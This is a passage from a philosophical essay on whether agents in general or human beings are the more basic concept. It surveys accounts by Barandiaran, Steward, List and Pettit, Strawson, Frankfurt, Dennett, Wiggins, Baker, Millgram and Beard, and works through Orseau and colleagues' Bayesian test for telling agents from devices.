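- Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is not symmetrical, because the agent's state changes p, one part of Q, during some interval T. The diver changes the conditions of her interaction with her surroundings when her leg muscles remove her contact with the rock, whereas the woman who slips makes no such change.

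The remaining condition is a norm, a standard by which the agent can fail. The standard has to be the agent's own and not an observer's. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from an individual and have their source in her, but they are not her actions, because they serve no goal of hers. Planets don't meet the condition either, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature.

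The full definition, slightly simplified, tries to derive all of this from organisation. A system is an agent with respect to a particular interaction with its environment if and only if:

1. it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and enables at least one of the others, so that any of them would run down in isolation;
2. the network depends on certain conditions, which in turn depend on the environment;
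3. the system alters the constraints on the interaction; and
4. the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

The first clause supplies the individual. The second and fourth supply the norm, because some changes keep the network going and others would end it. The third makes the system a source of activity. A bacterium that swims toward food by changing how its flagella turn satisfies all four. A cell does not if sugar just seeps through its membrane, because the cell modulates nothing. A kitten whose mother pulls it close to keep it warm does not either, because the warmth is good for the kitten but the mother brings it about. Other writers have used the kitten to argue that whether it qualifies depends on where an observer draws the boundary.

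Barandiaran and colleagues' definition does not require metabolism, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as doing so. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the processes in the network could be habits or patterns of brain activity. AlphaZero still does not qualify, because they exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a function that a designer has set for a program to optimise.

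They also concede some gaps. One is that the modeller often decides whether a change counts as modulation or as another ordinary variable in the interaction. This is awkward for a definition meant to make agency independent of observers.

### The power to refrain

Steward is not convinced that cells act. The direction a paramecium swims depends on fairly few factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If these factors turned out to settle its movements completely, she thinks, the paramecium would have nothing left to settle, and would be no more the agent of those movements than an unconscious man is the agent of his fall from a roof.

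Her own account, in The Philosophers' Magazine, starts with rust. We say that oxygen and water act on iron, but we could as well say that the iron acts on them, since none of these substances is more active than the others. To separate the active from the passive, she borrows a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve, because it must dissolve when placed in water under the right conditions. A green plant's power to photosynthesise is also one-way. A two-way power is a power to do something or not do it in the same circumstances, as when a woman can either raise her arm now or leave it where it is. On her account, agents are the things with two-way powers.

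On this definition, many animals are agents and plants are not. An animal guided by instinct can still be an agent, because instinct sets its general aims but often leaves the details open. A cow cannot choose whether to be a grazing animal, but it can choose which way to wander across the field. A dog can urinate now or run after a stick. A spider has fewer options, but it may still settle where to build its web, and the jumping spider *Portia* seems to have settled how to reach its prey.

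Steward's account depends on a large assumption about physics. If every movement follows inevitably from earlier events, nothing has a two-way power, and there are no agents, human or otherwise. Steward accepts this and concludes that the world is not like that. She also has to explain how an animal can settle something that earlier events do not determine without the outcome being mere chance, and she grants that this takes a good deal more metaphysics. A sceptic may suspect that the cow seems different from the paramecium only because we know fewer of the factors that move the cow.

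### Groups

Christian List and Philip Pettit also count companies as agents, but for different reasons. In *Group Agency* (2011), they use List's definition of an agent as something with beliefs, desires and the capacity to act on them. The definition does not mention bodies. They mainly respond to the suspicion that a company's "beliefs" are just a tally of its members' beliefs.

Suppose three directors have to decide whether to open a factory. They agree that they should open it if and only if there is enough demand and the firm can afford it.

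| | Enough demand? | Affordable? | Open the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for questions linked in this way, no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, apply the same rule to each question and always return a consistent result. To act coherently, a company therefore has to depart from the majority vote on at least one question. It might vote only on the two conditions and open the factory, even though two of the three directors judge that it shouldn't. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes on the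 same questions, and that treating the group as an agent in its own right tells us something we would otherwise miss. Velasquez could still reply that the directors designed the procedure and that people carry out its results.

It is less clear whether a company also meets the conditions in *Defining Agency*. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups do, because communication among the members creates and sustains the group's boundary and norms. She reports John Mingers's objection that a cell produces its own parts but a group does not produce its members, who can leave and can belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating acts of communication as the parts of a social system, since they do produce further acts of communication. Tomczyk still holds that some groups meet the conditions, but she accepts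 that their living members enable them to do so. This dependence has limited bearing on which concept comes first, because although companies depend on people for their existence, as honey depends on bees, a definition of "group agent" need not mention *Homo sapiens*.

### Five cases

The table applies the four definitions to the same cases. Some of the answers are natural extensions that the philosophers do not spell out.

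| Case | Burge | Barandiaran and colleagues | Steward | List and Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | Yes | Yes, though not of her tremors | Yes | Yes |
| Spider | Yes | Yes | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes, if it represents its surroundings |
| Bacterium | Yes, when the whole cell swims | Yes, when it swims toward food | Probably not | Only if its chemical states represent anything |
| Thermostat | No; it is not an organism | No; it does not maintain itself, and its user sets the norm | No; it cannot refrain | Only if its reading and its setting count as belief and desire |
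| Company | No; it is not an organism | Disputed | No; it is not an animal | Yes |

The definitions are almost as consistent about the spider as about the human being. The uncontested cases are animals that move themselves, which fits Steward's claim that human agency is first of all a kind of animal agency. A human-first theorist can fairly object that if "agent" had a clear general meaning, its defenders should not disagree this much about the bacteria and companies in the lower rows. But defining agents by their resemblance to us would not settle those rows either, since people would disagree about how far a bacterium resembles us.

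### What the human starting point leaves out

Steward also thinks that neglecting animals has distorted philosophers' view of people. On the causal theory, whether a bird acts depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions. A bird in its first breeding season weaves an intricate nest, perhaps with no idea what the nest is for, so it is doubtful that it intends to build one. Some philosophers conclude that the bird does not act, but Steward thinks they should doubt the theory instead.

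The same theory does not easily account for much of what people do, such as absent-mindedly scratching an itch or fiddling with a ring while listening to a friend. Steward counts these as actions, although the agent may neither intend nor want them. A defender of the standard view can insist that such movements are intentional under some description, or else deny that they are actions. But denying it puts fiddling with a ring in the same class as a Parkinson's tremor. Both are unintended movements with a source inside the body, but only the fiddling is something a person does. We can explain that difference with a general notion of an animal controlling its body, but not with a theory built on intention.

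Jamieson (2018), in his own *Animal Agency*, places the complaint in a longer history. Research on animals has led people to accept that other species share most of the properties once thought to set humans apart, including sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain. People have been more hesitant to accept this about agency. Jamieson argues that we should feel the same pressure to bring accounts of human and animal agency together, and sketches what follows if agency is continuous between humans and other animals. But continuity by itself favours neither starting point, since an account that begins with human beings can also treat agency as continuous.

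Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers' usual model, human intentional action, makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. If you start with a woman poisoning a well and take away her reasons, her plan and her knowledge of what she is doing, you are left with a moving arm and no way to tell from the description whether she or somebody else is moving it. Similarly, you can say how a spider's walk falls short of human action, but not how it differs from a leaf blowing across the floor. Pacherie therefore first asks what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to be genuine agency, and then turns to conscious and joint action. Her point is about the best order of inquiry, so a human-first theorist might accept it and still say that we recognise the spider's walk as agency only because we know our own.

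### Is the general notion too thin?

A critic may say that the general notion of agency explains nothing we wanted to know about human action. Knowing that a woman guides her movements, or maintains herself by altering her surroundings, does very little to explain why she kept a promise that cost her money. The critic can add that the notion explains little about animals either. Some biologists hold that we should explain an organism's goal-directed behaviour by natural selection, and that calling the organism an agent adds no testable prediction.

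Part of this objection mistakes what a definition is for. The definition of "mammal" does not explain why bats fly, but that is no reason to define mammals by starting from bats. A theorist who claims only that agents in general come first in definition can leave promises to a theory of promising. A theorist who claims that they come first in explanation must also show how the human forms of agency arise from the simple ones. Barandiaran and colleagues list intentional, reflective and linguistic agency among the matters they have not addressed. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) returns to the task and traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. Such a path has to cross the large gap between protocells and creatures that can make promises, and it would have to show what the new organisation makes possible at each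 stage.

Starting from agents in general also need not mean treating human agency as animal agency with reason simply added. Steward finds Boyle's account of rational animals convincing and agrees that reason transforms the whole form of an animal's life, yet she still classes human agency as a kind of animal agency. The comparison with red and colour shows how she can hold both views. She also separates moral responsibility from agency. A dog may follow the social rules of its pack and even be moved by another's distress, but we do not hold it responsible. Steward thinks this is because it lacks understanding, not agency. She can therefore say what is special about people without denying that dogs act.

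### Borrowed words

The other serious objection is that the general definitions bring the human case back in through their vocabulary. We first apply the words "goal", "norm" and "control" to people, so a biologist who says that a bacterium has a goal may mean only that it behaves as a person with a goal would. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) discusses a well-known film by Rogers in which a white blood cell seems to hunt down a bacterium. Viewers can hardly help seeing a chase, and the story feels dangerously anthropomorphic. But the Foundation adds that it is not obvious why we should allow purposes in our own behaviour and rule them out in advance for simpler organisms.

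A word's origin does not determine what it means now. Physicists borrowed "current" from rivers, but they define electric current as the charge that passes a point per unit of time, with no mention of water. "Goal" could likewise be defined with no mention of human beings, provided that somebody supplies a comparable definition.

Barandiaran and colleagues claim to have defined agency without starting from human beings. Their definition uses processes, dependence, constraints and maintenance, none of which presupposes an agent, let alone a human one. The weak point is the word "norm". A starving bacterium's processes will stop unless it finds food, but it is a further step to say that the bacterium *ought* to find food, or that it fails if it does not. A critic will say that we add this judgment ourselves because we care about dying. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that anything which exists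 only by continually doing something has a stake in doing it, whether or not anyone is observing. A hunger striker is another difficult case, because she deliberately acts against her own survival. They can reply that she maintains something else, such as a way of life or a set of commitments, but the definition rules out less as more things count as maintained.

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti use the borrowing objection to argue for a sparer definition. They think the 2009 definition still relies on notions such as perception and action. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions, where "modelling" can mean no more than sorting inputs into categories. They accept that a system of four electrons could therefore be an agent, and in principle even a single electron.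 This will satisfy few people who want to know what spiders and human beings have in common. The example suggests that removing human associations too thoroughly can leave a definition unable to explain how agents differ from other things, which was its purpose.

Steward takes a middle course. She agrees that we borrow the language of action when we talk about inanimate things such as wind and acid, but says we borrow it from the animate world in general. She introduces the two-way power, a power to do something or not in the same circumstances, with the example of raising her own arm, since that is the case her readers know best. But her definition doesn't depend on this example, and whether a cow has such a power depends on facts about the cow.

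## Views on which neither the agent nor the human being is basic

Some philosophers begin with the person rather than with agents in general or human beings. Others doubt that "agent" names a single thing, in which case nothing could be more or less basic than it.

### Strawson on persons

In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson asks why we ascribe states of consciousness to anything at all, and why we ascribe them to the same thing to which we ascribe height and weight. When a woman says that she is tired and six feet tall, she seems to be talking about one thing. Descartes would say there are two, a mind that is tired and a body that is tall. Strawson also considers a "no-ownership" theory, on which experiences belong to nothing and merely depend on the state of a particular body (Bayne 2001, *Strawson on Persons (1959)*).

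Strawson thinks nobody can state the no-ownership theory without contradicting it. Its defender wants to say something like "All my experiences depend on body B." If he leaves out "my", the claim is false, because other people's experiences depend on other bodies. If "my experiences" just means "the experiences that depend on body B", the claim is trivial, but he meant to state a fact that could have been otherwise. To say what he means, he needs the idea of owning an experience, which he rejects.

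Against Descartes, Strawson argues as follows:

1. You can ascribe experiences to yourself only if you are able to ascribe them to others.
2. You can do that only if you can pick out other subjects of experience.
3. You cannot pick them out if they are purely mental things.
4. So if subjects of experience were purely mental, you could not ascribe experiences to anyone, including yourself.

The opening premise is that a person can describe her own experiences only if she knows how to apply the same words to others. This is surprising, because a woman can tell that she is dizzy without checking how she behaves. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, reads Strawson's defence as a point about predicates. Expressions such as "is tall" and "is dizzy" make sense when applied to any number of individuals. If the woman did not know when it would be correct to call someone else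 dizzy, her word would apply only to her, so it would not be a predicate and she could not use it to describe herself. But she never has to call anyone else dizzy. The only conscious being in the universe could still call itself lonely, provided it knew when the word would be true of another.

Strawson defends the third premise against a follower of Descartes who tries to pick out another mind as the one connected to that body in the way that his own mind is connected to this body. Strawson replies that by speaking of his own mind, the Cartesian already assumes the ability he is trying to explain. Also, nothing in the idea of a pure mind rules out any number of exactly similar minds being connected to the same body, and they would have no positions in space by which to tell them apart.

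Strawson concludes that experiences and physical characteristics belong to the same thing, which he calls a person. On Latta's reading, the concept of a person is "logically primitive" in relation to that of a pure mind because we can't build the concept of a person from that of a pure mind, whereas we can form the idea of a pure mind only by starting from a person and imagining the body gone. Strawson also denies that a person is a body with a mind added. But Alakkalkunnel and Kanzian note in *Strawson's Concept of Person* that he treats material bodies as no less basic than persons, so the concept of a person does not come before that of a stone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, his general assumption is that core common-sense concepts, including "person" and "body", don't need to be justified by reducing them to anything simpler.

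The argument's most doubtful step is the inference that if a predicate can meaningfully apply to something, the speaker must know how to tell whether it does. Someone might understand the claim that other people feel dizzy and still have no way to tell whether they do. Strawson could ask what her understanding would then consist in, but asking for an explanation would not prove his point. Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, finds Strawson's two opening questions and some of his main arguments dubious, but thinks he describes how we think about ourselves accurately and insightfully.

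Actions have a special place in that description. Strawson distinguishes M-predicates, such as "weighs ten stone", from P-predicates, such as "is depressed", which imply that their subject is conscious. We apply P-predicates to others by observing them, but usually to ourselves without observation. Strawson insists that the words mean the same in both cases. Coiling a rope is an especially clear example, because the man coiling it knows what he is doing without watching his hands, a bystander can see what he is doing from his movements, and both would plainly be describing the same action.

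Strawson's claim that persons come first rules out defining an agent as a mind that operates a body. It doesn't settle whether agents in general or human beings come first, because Strawson uses "person" in a technical sense. As Latta points out, a neighbour's pet canary is a person on Strawson's definition, since it has both experiences and a body. An ant is one too if it feels anything. The claim therefore means that conscious creatures with bodies come before minds, which both agent-first and human-first theorists can accept.

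### Frankfurt and the two addicts

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Frankfurt complained that Strawson had misapplied the valuable word "person" by using it for anything with both mental and physical properties. Many animals have both without being persons in any normal sense. English has no common word for everything that has both, but Frankfurt did not think this was a good reason to use "person". He wanted the word to capture the features that concern us most about ourselves, which other species might have and some human beings might lack.

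Frankfurt argues that having desires about desires is not quite enough to make someone a person. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to know what their craving is like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, so he doesn't want the craving to control what he does. A person must have "second-order volitions", which means that she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

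Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug instead, he can say that it moved him against his will. The other may also have some desire to abstain, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls such an agent a "wanton". In his view, very young children and all non-human animals with desires are wantons.

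Watson objects that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the struggling addict did not care about his desire to be free of the craving, he would be a wanton with respect to his second-order desires. He must identify with that desire, and adding further levels of desire doesn't explain what identifying with a desire is.

Even if Frankfurt can answer this, persons do not come first on his account. He defines a wanton as an agent who has desires but no second-order volitions, so he needs the notion of an agent before he can say what a person is. This fits his remarks about spiders.

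### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), also builds persons out of something simpler. He lists six necessary conditions for being a person:

1. It is rational.
2. We can ascribe consciousness, or mental states more generally, to it.
3. Others take a certain attitude toward it, which partly makes it a person.
4. It can take the same kind of attitude in return.
5. It can communicate in words.
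6. It is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

Strawson's definition supplies the second condition, and Dennett explains the last partly through Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Rationality, mental states and the attitude of others depend on one another. Together they define what Dennett calls an intentional system, anything whose behaviour we can predict by taking the intentional stance toward it. This large class includes a chess computer and even a potted ivy that "seeks" the light round a corner.

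To take the attitude in return, something must have beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. Dennett discusses a dog who wanted the chair her master was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have meant him to believe something false. But she may only have learned that scratching makes him get up, and Dennett prefers this more modest explanation. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing does meet the condition, even though it acts by instinct, because we explain why birds evolved this trick by its effect on what predators believe.

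Dennett argues that speech requires more. He relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's account, on which meaning something by an utterance involves intending the hearer to recognise one's intention. Suppose a man's daughter breaks some china, and he leaves the pieces where his wife will see them. He wants his wife to believe something, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he was involved. Dennett infers that speech depends on the ability to have intentions about other people's intentions, and that this ability doesn't depend on speech. Davidson's order is the reverse, with language first.

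The special kind of consciousness comes last because it depends on speech. Someone who can say why she is acting can respond to arguments for doing something else, so we can hold her responsible. She can also try to get rid of a desire by asking herself why she has it and offering herself reasons or threats, much as she would with another person. Dennett thinks this is why only persons have second-order volitions.

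He does not claim that meeting all six conditions is enough to be a person. "Person" describes an ideal that human beings only approximate, and any cutoff would be arbitrary. The ideal includes acting justly, so if a man knowingly and freely does wrong, the facts that make him blameworthy also give us a reason to doubt that he is a person.

If Dennett is right, "person" is too complex to be a starting point. "Human being" isn't one either, since he thinks we could recognise persons who aren't human, even though we don't here and now. But Dennett is ordering abilities by which depend on which, so a follower of Strawson can accept that creatures had beliefs before any of them could speak, and still hold that *we* first understand what a belief is by dealing with persons.

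### Wiggins and Baker

The British philosopher David Wiggins tied persons more closely to human beings. In *Sameness and Substance* (1980) he proposed that a person is an animal of a species whose physical makeup makes its typical members thinking beings, with reason and reflection, and typically enables them to think of themselves as the same thing at different times and places. Wiggins took the description of a thinking being from John Locke, but applied it to the species rather than the individual. On this view, a newborn and a patient in a coma are persons even though neither can reflect on anything.

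This definition doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*, so another species could meet it. But Wiggins also doubted that anyone could complete the list of things that make a creature a person. We have to rely on examples, as people did with water before they knew its composition, and our examples are human beings. Any other candidate would have to resemble us enough that we could make sense of its life.

One objection comes from the history of the word "person". In a 1938 essay, the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss traced the idea of a person from ritual roles and masks, through legal status in Rome and Christian ideas about the soul, to the modern self. If everyday use mixes several of these meanings, some of them conflicting, it can't lead us to one fixed concept. Lawyers, for example, call a company a person. Wiggins could set that meaning aside as technical, but he would then be choosing which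 sense to analyse rather than finding it in the way people speak. Even if he chose well, he would have established a human-first view only of persons. A spider isn't a person, and his argument doesn't show that we need the human case to understand how a spider can act.

In *Tätigsein und die Erste-Person-Perspektive* ("Agency and the First-Person Perspective"), Lynne Baker (2008) connects agents and persons without relying on species. She holds that every agent and every person has a first-person perspective, though these perspectives differ in kind. On her view, all persons are agents and all moral agents are persons, but not all agents are persons and not all persons are moral agents.

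Elsewhere Baker distinguishes a rudimentary perspective from a robust one. A dog has only the rudimentary kind. It perceives things from where it is and acts on what it wants, but has no concept of itself. A being with the robust kind can think of itself *as* itself. Suppose a man sees a shabby figure in a shop mirror and thinks, "That man needs a new coat." He is thinking about himself, but not as himself until he realises, "That's me." Baker holds that a human infant has only a rudimentary perspective but is still a person, because it belongs to a kind that normally develops the robust one.

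The patient in the coma is a difficulty for the claim that all persons are agents, because if he is still a person, Baker has to count him as an agent although he can't act at present. It is also unclear whether the perspective is more basic than agency. If having even a rudimentary perspective partly consists in pursuing what one wants, then explaining agency by it is circular. Still, her classification suits the agent-first view better than the human-first one, because it makes "agent" a wider category than "person" and needs no reference to *Homo sapiens*.

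### Whether "agent" names one thing

The American philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks it is a mistake to look for a feature that all agents share. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden, 2018) discusses his proposal that "agent" and "action" work the way Wittgenstein thought "game" does. Chess and football are both competitive, and football and a child's game of catch both use a ball, but no single feature makes all of them games.

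Millgram argues against "constitutivists", who try to derive rules for how to live from what it is to be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes the form that many of these arguments take. Practical reasoning is working out what to do, and to do something is to act, so the forms of practical reasoning should follow from the structure of action. This argument fails if actions have no common structure.

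Millgram's evidence is that every interesting proposal about what actions have in common has exceptions. Even modest proposals do, such as that an action moves toward an end point or divides into smaller steps. Walden replies that philosophers may not have found the right account yet. Past failures are a good guide to future ones only if the cases are alike, and Millgram himself thinks agents are very unlike one another. Walden adds that we can be more confident about games, because people invented them and they are unlikely to have a hidden nature.

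In another argument, Millgram compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Both describe ways of controlling a process, and programmers had to invent theirs. He thinks asking which structure every action must have is as silly as claiming that a program must by its nature be written in COBOL, an early business language. He would instead ask which structures we could design and what we would gain from them. He calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers", who can make themselves into French professors or helicopter gunners and later become something else. He contrasts us with an imaginary creature, Piltdown Man, that picks a way of life to suit its surroundings soon after birth and never changes it.

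Walden points out that the ability to reprogram oneself is a fixed feature of such agents, so Millgram hasn't shown that they lack a nature. Walden suggests instead that agency resembles art. Artists keep extending what counts as art, but an audience has to be able to recognise the result as art, so people never stop arguing about the limits. Similarly, someone who invents a new way of living needs others to recognise it as a way of living.

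Both arguments are mainly about human agency. Walden grants that a little zoology could tell us what is distinctive about a squirrel's agency. If he is right, human beings are a poor starting point for a definition, because human agency is the kind whose nature is least settled. But an account based on simpler animals might still succeed.

In *What are Actions?*, Zardai (2016) gives a simpler reason for denying that the title question has a single correct answer, which is that "action" can mean either a doing or a thing done. If two women vote, they do the same thing, but there are two doings. A definition of action therefore needs to specify which sense it covers, but the ambiguity doesn't show that either sense depends on the human case.

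### Beard's argument about natural kinds

The philosopher S. J. Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is rather than our purposes. Gold is a standard example, since its atoms all have 79 protons. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. For Beard, a natural kind has either a clear boundary or a clear property that its members have to some degree, and agency has neither. Beard compares agency with personal identity as the British philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that calling someone the same person as before sums up facts about how her earlier and later states are connected, rather than stating a deep further fact. Similarly, calling something an agent may sum up facts about how it keeps its boundaries, models itself and processes information. This summary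 works well when people apply it to each other, but it may mislead us about other things.

Beard says that we ordinarily use "agent" for things more or less like us, which we can predict by asking what we would do in their place. This resembles the human-first view, except that Beard says we are not like the agents we imagine ourselves to be either. Human behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and "agent" is a simplified description of it.

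Beard worries mainly that people who treat agency as a natural kind also come to believe in an ideal form of it, and regard actual agents as imperfect versions. Millgram makes the related observation in *Bounded Agency* (2019) that recent philosophers have tried to understand real agents through an ideal one. In discussions of AI, the ideal is usually an agent that maximises utility, which means that one can assign a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The best-known argument for this ideal is that other agents can be "money-pumped", or led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

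Suppose a woman prefers being a good lawyer to being a mediocre one, but has no preference between either of these and being a writer. She might swap a good legal career for writing, and then writing for a mediocre legal career. She had no preference against either swap, yet she ends up with a career she likes less than her first. Beard answers that the woman can avoid this by giving up her current career only for one she strictly prefers. This rules out the first swap without requiring her to rank writing against law. Beard adds that almost any behaviour maximises *something*, so the fact that hers does too would not show that she has a single scale of value.

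One of several people who replied to Beard objected that the argument needs a clearer notion of a natural kind. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category can qualify by being useful in science, so agency may be as natural a kind as many others in biology. Beard concedes that "natural kind" is probably not itself a natural kind, and that our interests help to determine which boundaries seem clear to us. This concession weakens the argument's initial contrast. If usefulness is enough to make a category a natural kind, the fact that we find "agent" useful doesn't show that it isn't one.

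The same critic pointed out that maximising utility belongs to the theory of rationality, and that many accounts of agency, including those of Frankfurt, Burge and Steward, do without it. Beard accepts the distinction but thinks people often assume that agents will try to become rational. Another reply was that evolution makes agency a fairly natural category, at least for organisms that can sense things, move and handle objects. Beard answers that evolution often produces solutions that are merely good enough, so it gives no reason to expect perfect goal-seekers. That is a fair objection to the ideal of a perfect goal-seeker, but it doesn't refute the reply, because spiders and people could have something real in common without maximising anything.

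A further reply supports Beard. Computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers use "agent" in senses that only partly overlap, and something can be an agent in two of these senses but not in a third. If so, one can say whether "agent" comes before "human being" only after specifying the sense. For instance, the definition "a whole organism that guides its own movements" does not mention human beings, whatever lawyers mean by "agent".

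## Agency as a way of describing a thing

Beard treats "agent" as a simplified description that people find useful. Dennett goes further and makes usefulness in prediction the test of whether something has beliefs and desires.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess program's next move. On the physical stance, you measure the state of every transistor and use the laws of physics to calculate the move. Nobody could finish this calculation before the game ended. On the design stance, you ignore the physics, assume that the program works as its programmers intended, and follow the code through the positions it would examine, which is easier but still slow. On the intentional stance, you assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are, and you ask what a sensible player would do. If its queen is under attack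 and only one move saves it, you can predict that move in seconds without having seen the code.

The quick method often rules out the bad moves without picking out one of the good ones, and it fails if the program has a bug. The design stance has limits too. A contributor to *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, points out that you can't predict from a computer's design what it will do in liquid helium.

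Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires is just being a thing whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. The same contributor applies this to agents, arguing that if the program looks like an agent and we have no other way to predict it equally well, then it is an agent, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is *really* one underneath.

Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every movement of every human body from physics alone. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than we need to ascribe them to a thermostat. The LessWrong contributor infers that whether something has beliefs depends partly on what the observer is able to calculate. Dennett's own conclusion, in "True Believers" (1981), is more guarded. If the Martians watch a stockbroker order some shares, they can predict exactly how his finger will move over the phone, but they won't notice that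 he could have placed the same order with different movements and the market would have reacted the same way. Dennett thinks they would be missing a pattern that exists whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance, although an observer has to take that stance to see it.

### Weighing a goal against a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares how well two descriptions predict a system. A device description gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best serves that goal.

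A falling stone is a device on this test, because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks good moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. The network's rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal takes only a few words to state, so even a purely reactive system can be an agent.

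An observer seldom knows the exact rule or goal, so the calculation averages over many. Let x be the inputs so far and y the outputs. M<sub>d</sub>(y | x) is the probability that a device would produce these outputs, averaged over all the rules the observer considers, with more weight on those that seemed likelier beforehand. M<sub>g</sub>(y | x) is the same kind of average over goals. If the observer starts out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

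P(agent | x, y) = M<sub>g</sub>(y | x) / (M<sub>d</sub>(y | x) + M<sub>g</sub>(y | x))

In the ideal version, a rule whose description is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so every extra bit halves its weight.

The experiments use a simpler setup, a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a yellow triangle moves one cell at a time. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, each have a weight of 1/4. An agent takes a best step toward its balloon with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a mistake, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, and the calculation averages over all the habits it might have in each such situation.

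Suppose the triangle moves right twelve times along a corridor toward the red balloon, and the other balloons are behind it. For an agent that wants the red balloon, every move is a best move. The average of (1 − ε)<sup>12</sup> is 1/13, so M<sub>g</sub> is 1/4 × 1/13, or 1/52 (the other goals add almost nothing). A device is in the same situation all twelve times, and the average probability that it does the same thing each time is 3! × 12!/15!, or 1/455. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 455/507, about 0.90. If the red balloon were also behind the triangle, every move would be a mistake for an agent, and the probability would be less than one in ten thousand, even though the triangle's moves would be the same.

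A winding route makes the case for an agent much stronger. Suppose the route to the balloon is a staircase of short passages, two cells to the right and then two up, with a dead-end passage running straight on at each corner. The triangle makes twelve moves without an error. It can't see from what is in front of it when to turn, so a device that has just moved right goes right half the time and up half the time, and the same is true after a move up. M<sub>d</sub> falls to 1/1,680 squared, about one in 2.8 million, while M<sub>g</sub> is still 1/52, so the odds in favour of an agent rise to about 54,000 to 1. If the observer considers only devices that remember their last *two* moves, the odds fall to about 3,000 to 1, because such a device could climb the staircase by habit.

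Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along six kinds of path. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of M<sub>d</sub> and M<sub>g</sub>, so a lower number means a better description, and a gap of 2.3 means the better description is ten times as likely as the other.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
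| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these results are what people would expect. The agent that reached the blue balloon slowly still counts as an agent because the route was hard to find. The triangle that changed course counts as an agent only because, for this path, the calculation allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal, the number for an agent was 92.14, worse than the number for a device. An observer who had never considered that agents might change goals would have called the triangle a device.

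Two of the results show the limits of the method. Someone watching the triangle turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them, but the calculation could not test this because the only goals on its list were balloons. The method also gave the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description predicts that path well, because the formula only compares the two descriptions and cannot reject both.

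The ideal version also has a difficulty, because anyone who can write a program that plans can attach a goal to it and present the result as a device description. An agent description can therefore never be shorter than the best device description by more than the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions for the computing time they use. But agent descriptions aren't penalized for planning, so this may favor them too much and make everything look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest, for example, counting each bit of the goal twice, which gives a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup>. Nothing about the system itself determines whether two is the right factor. They accept this, and describe the answer as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

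### Kosoy's measure

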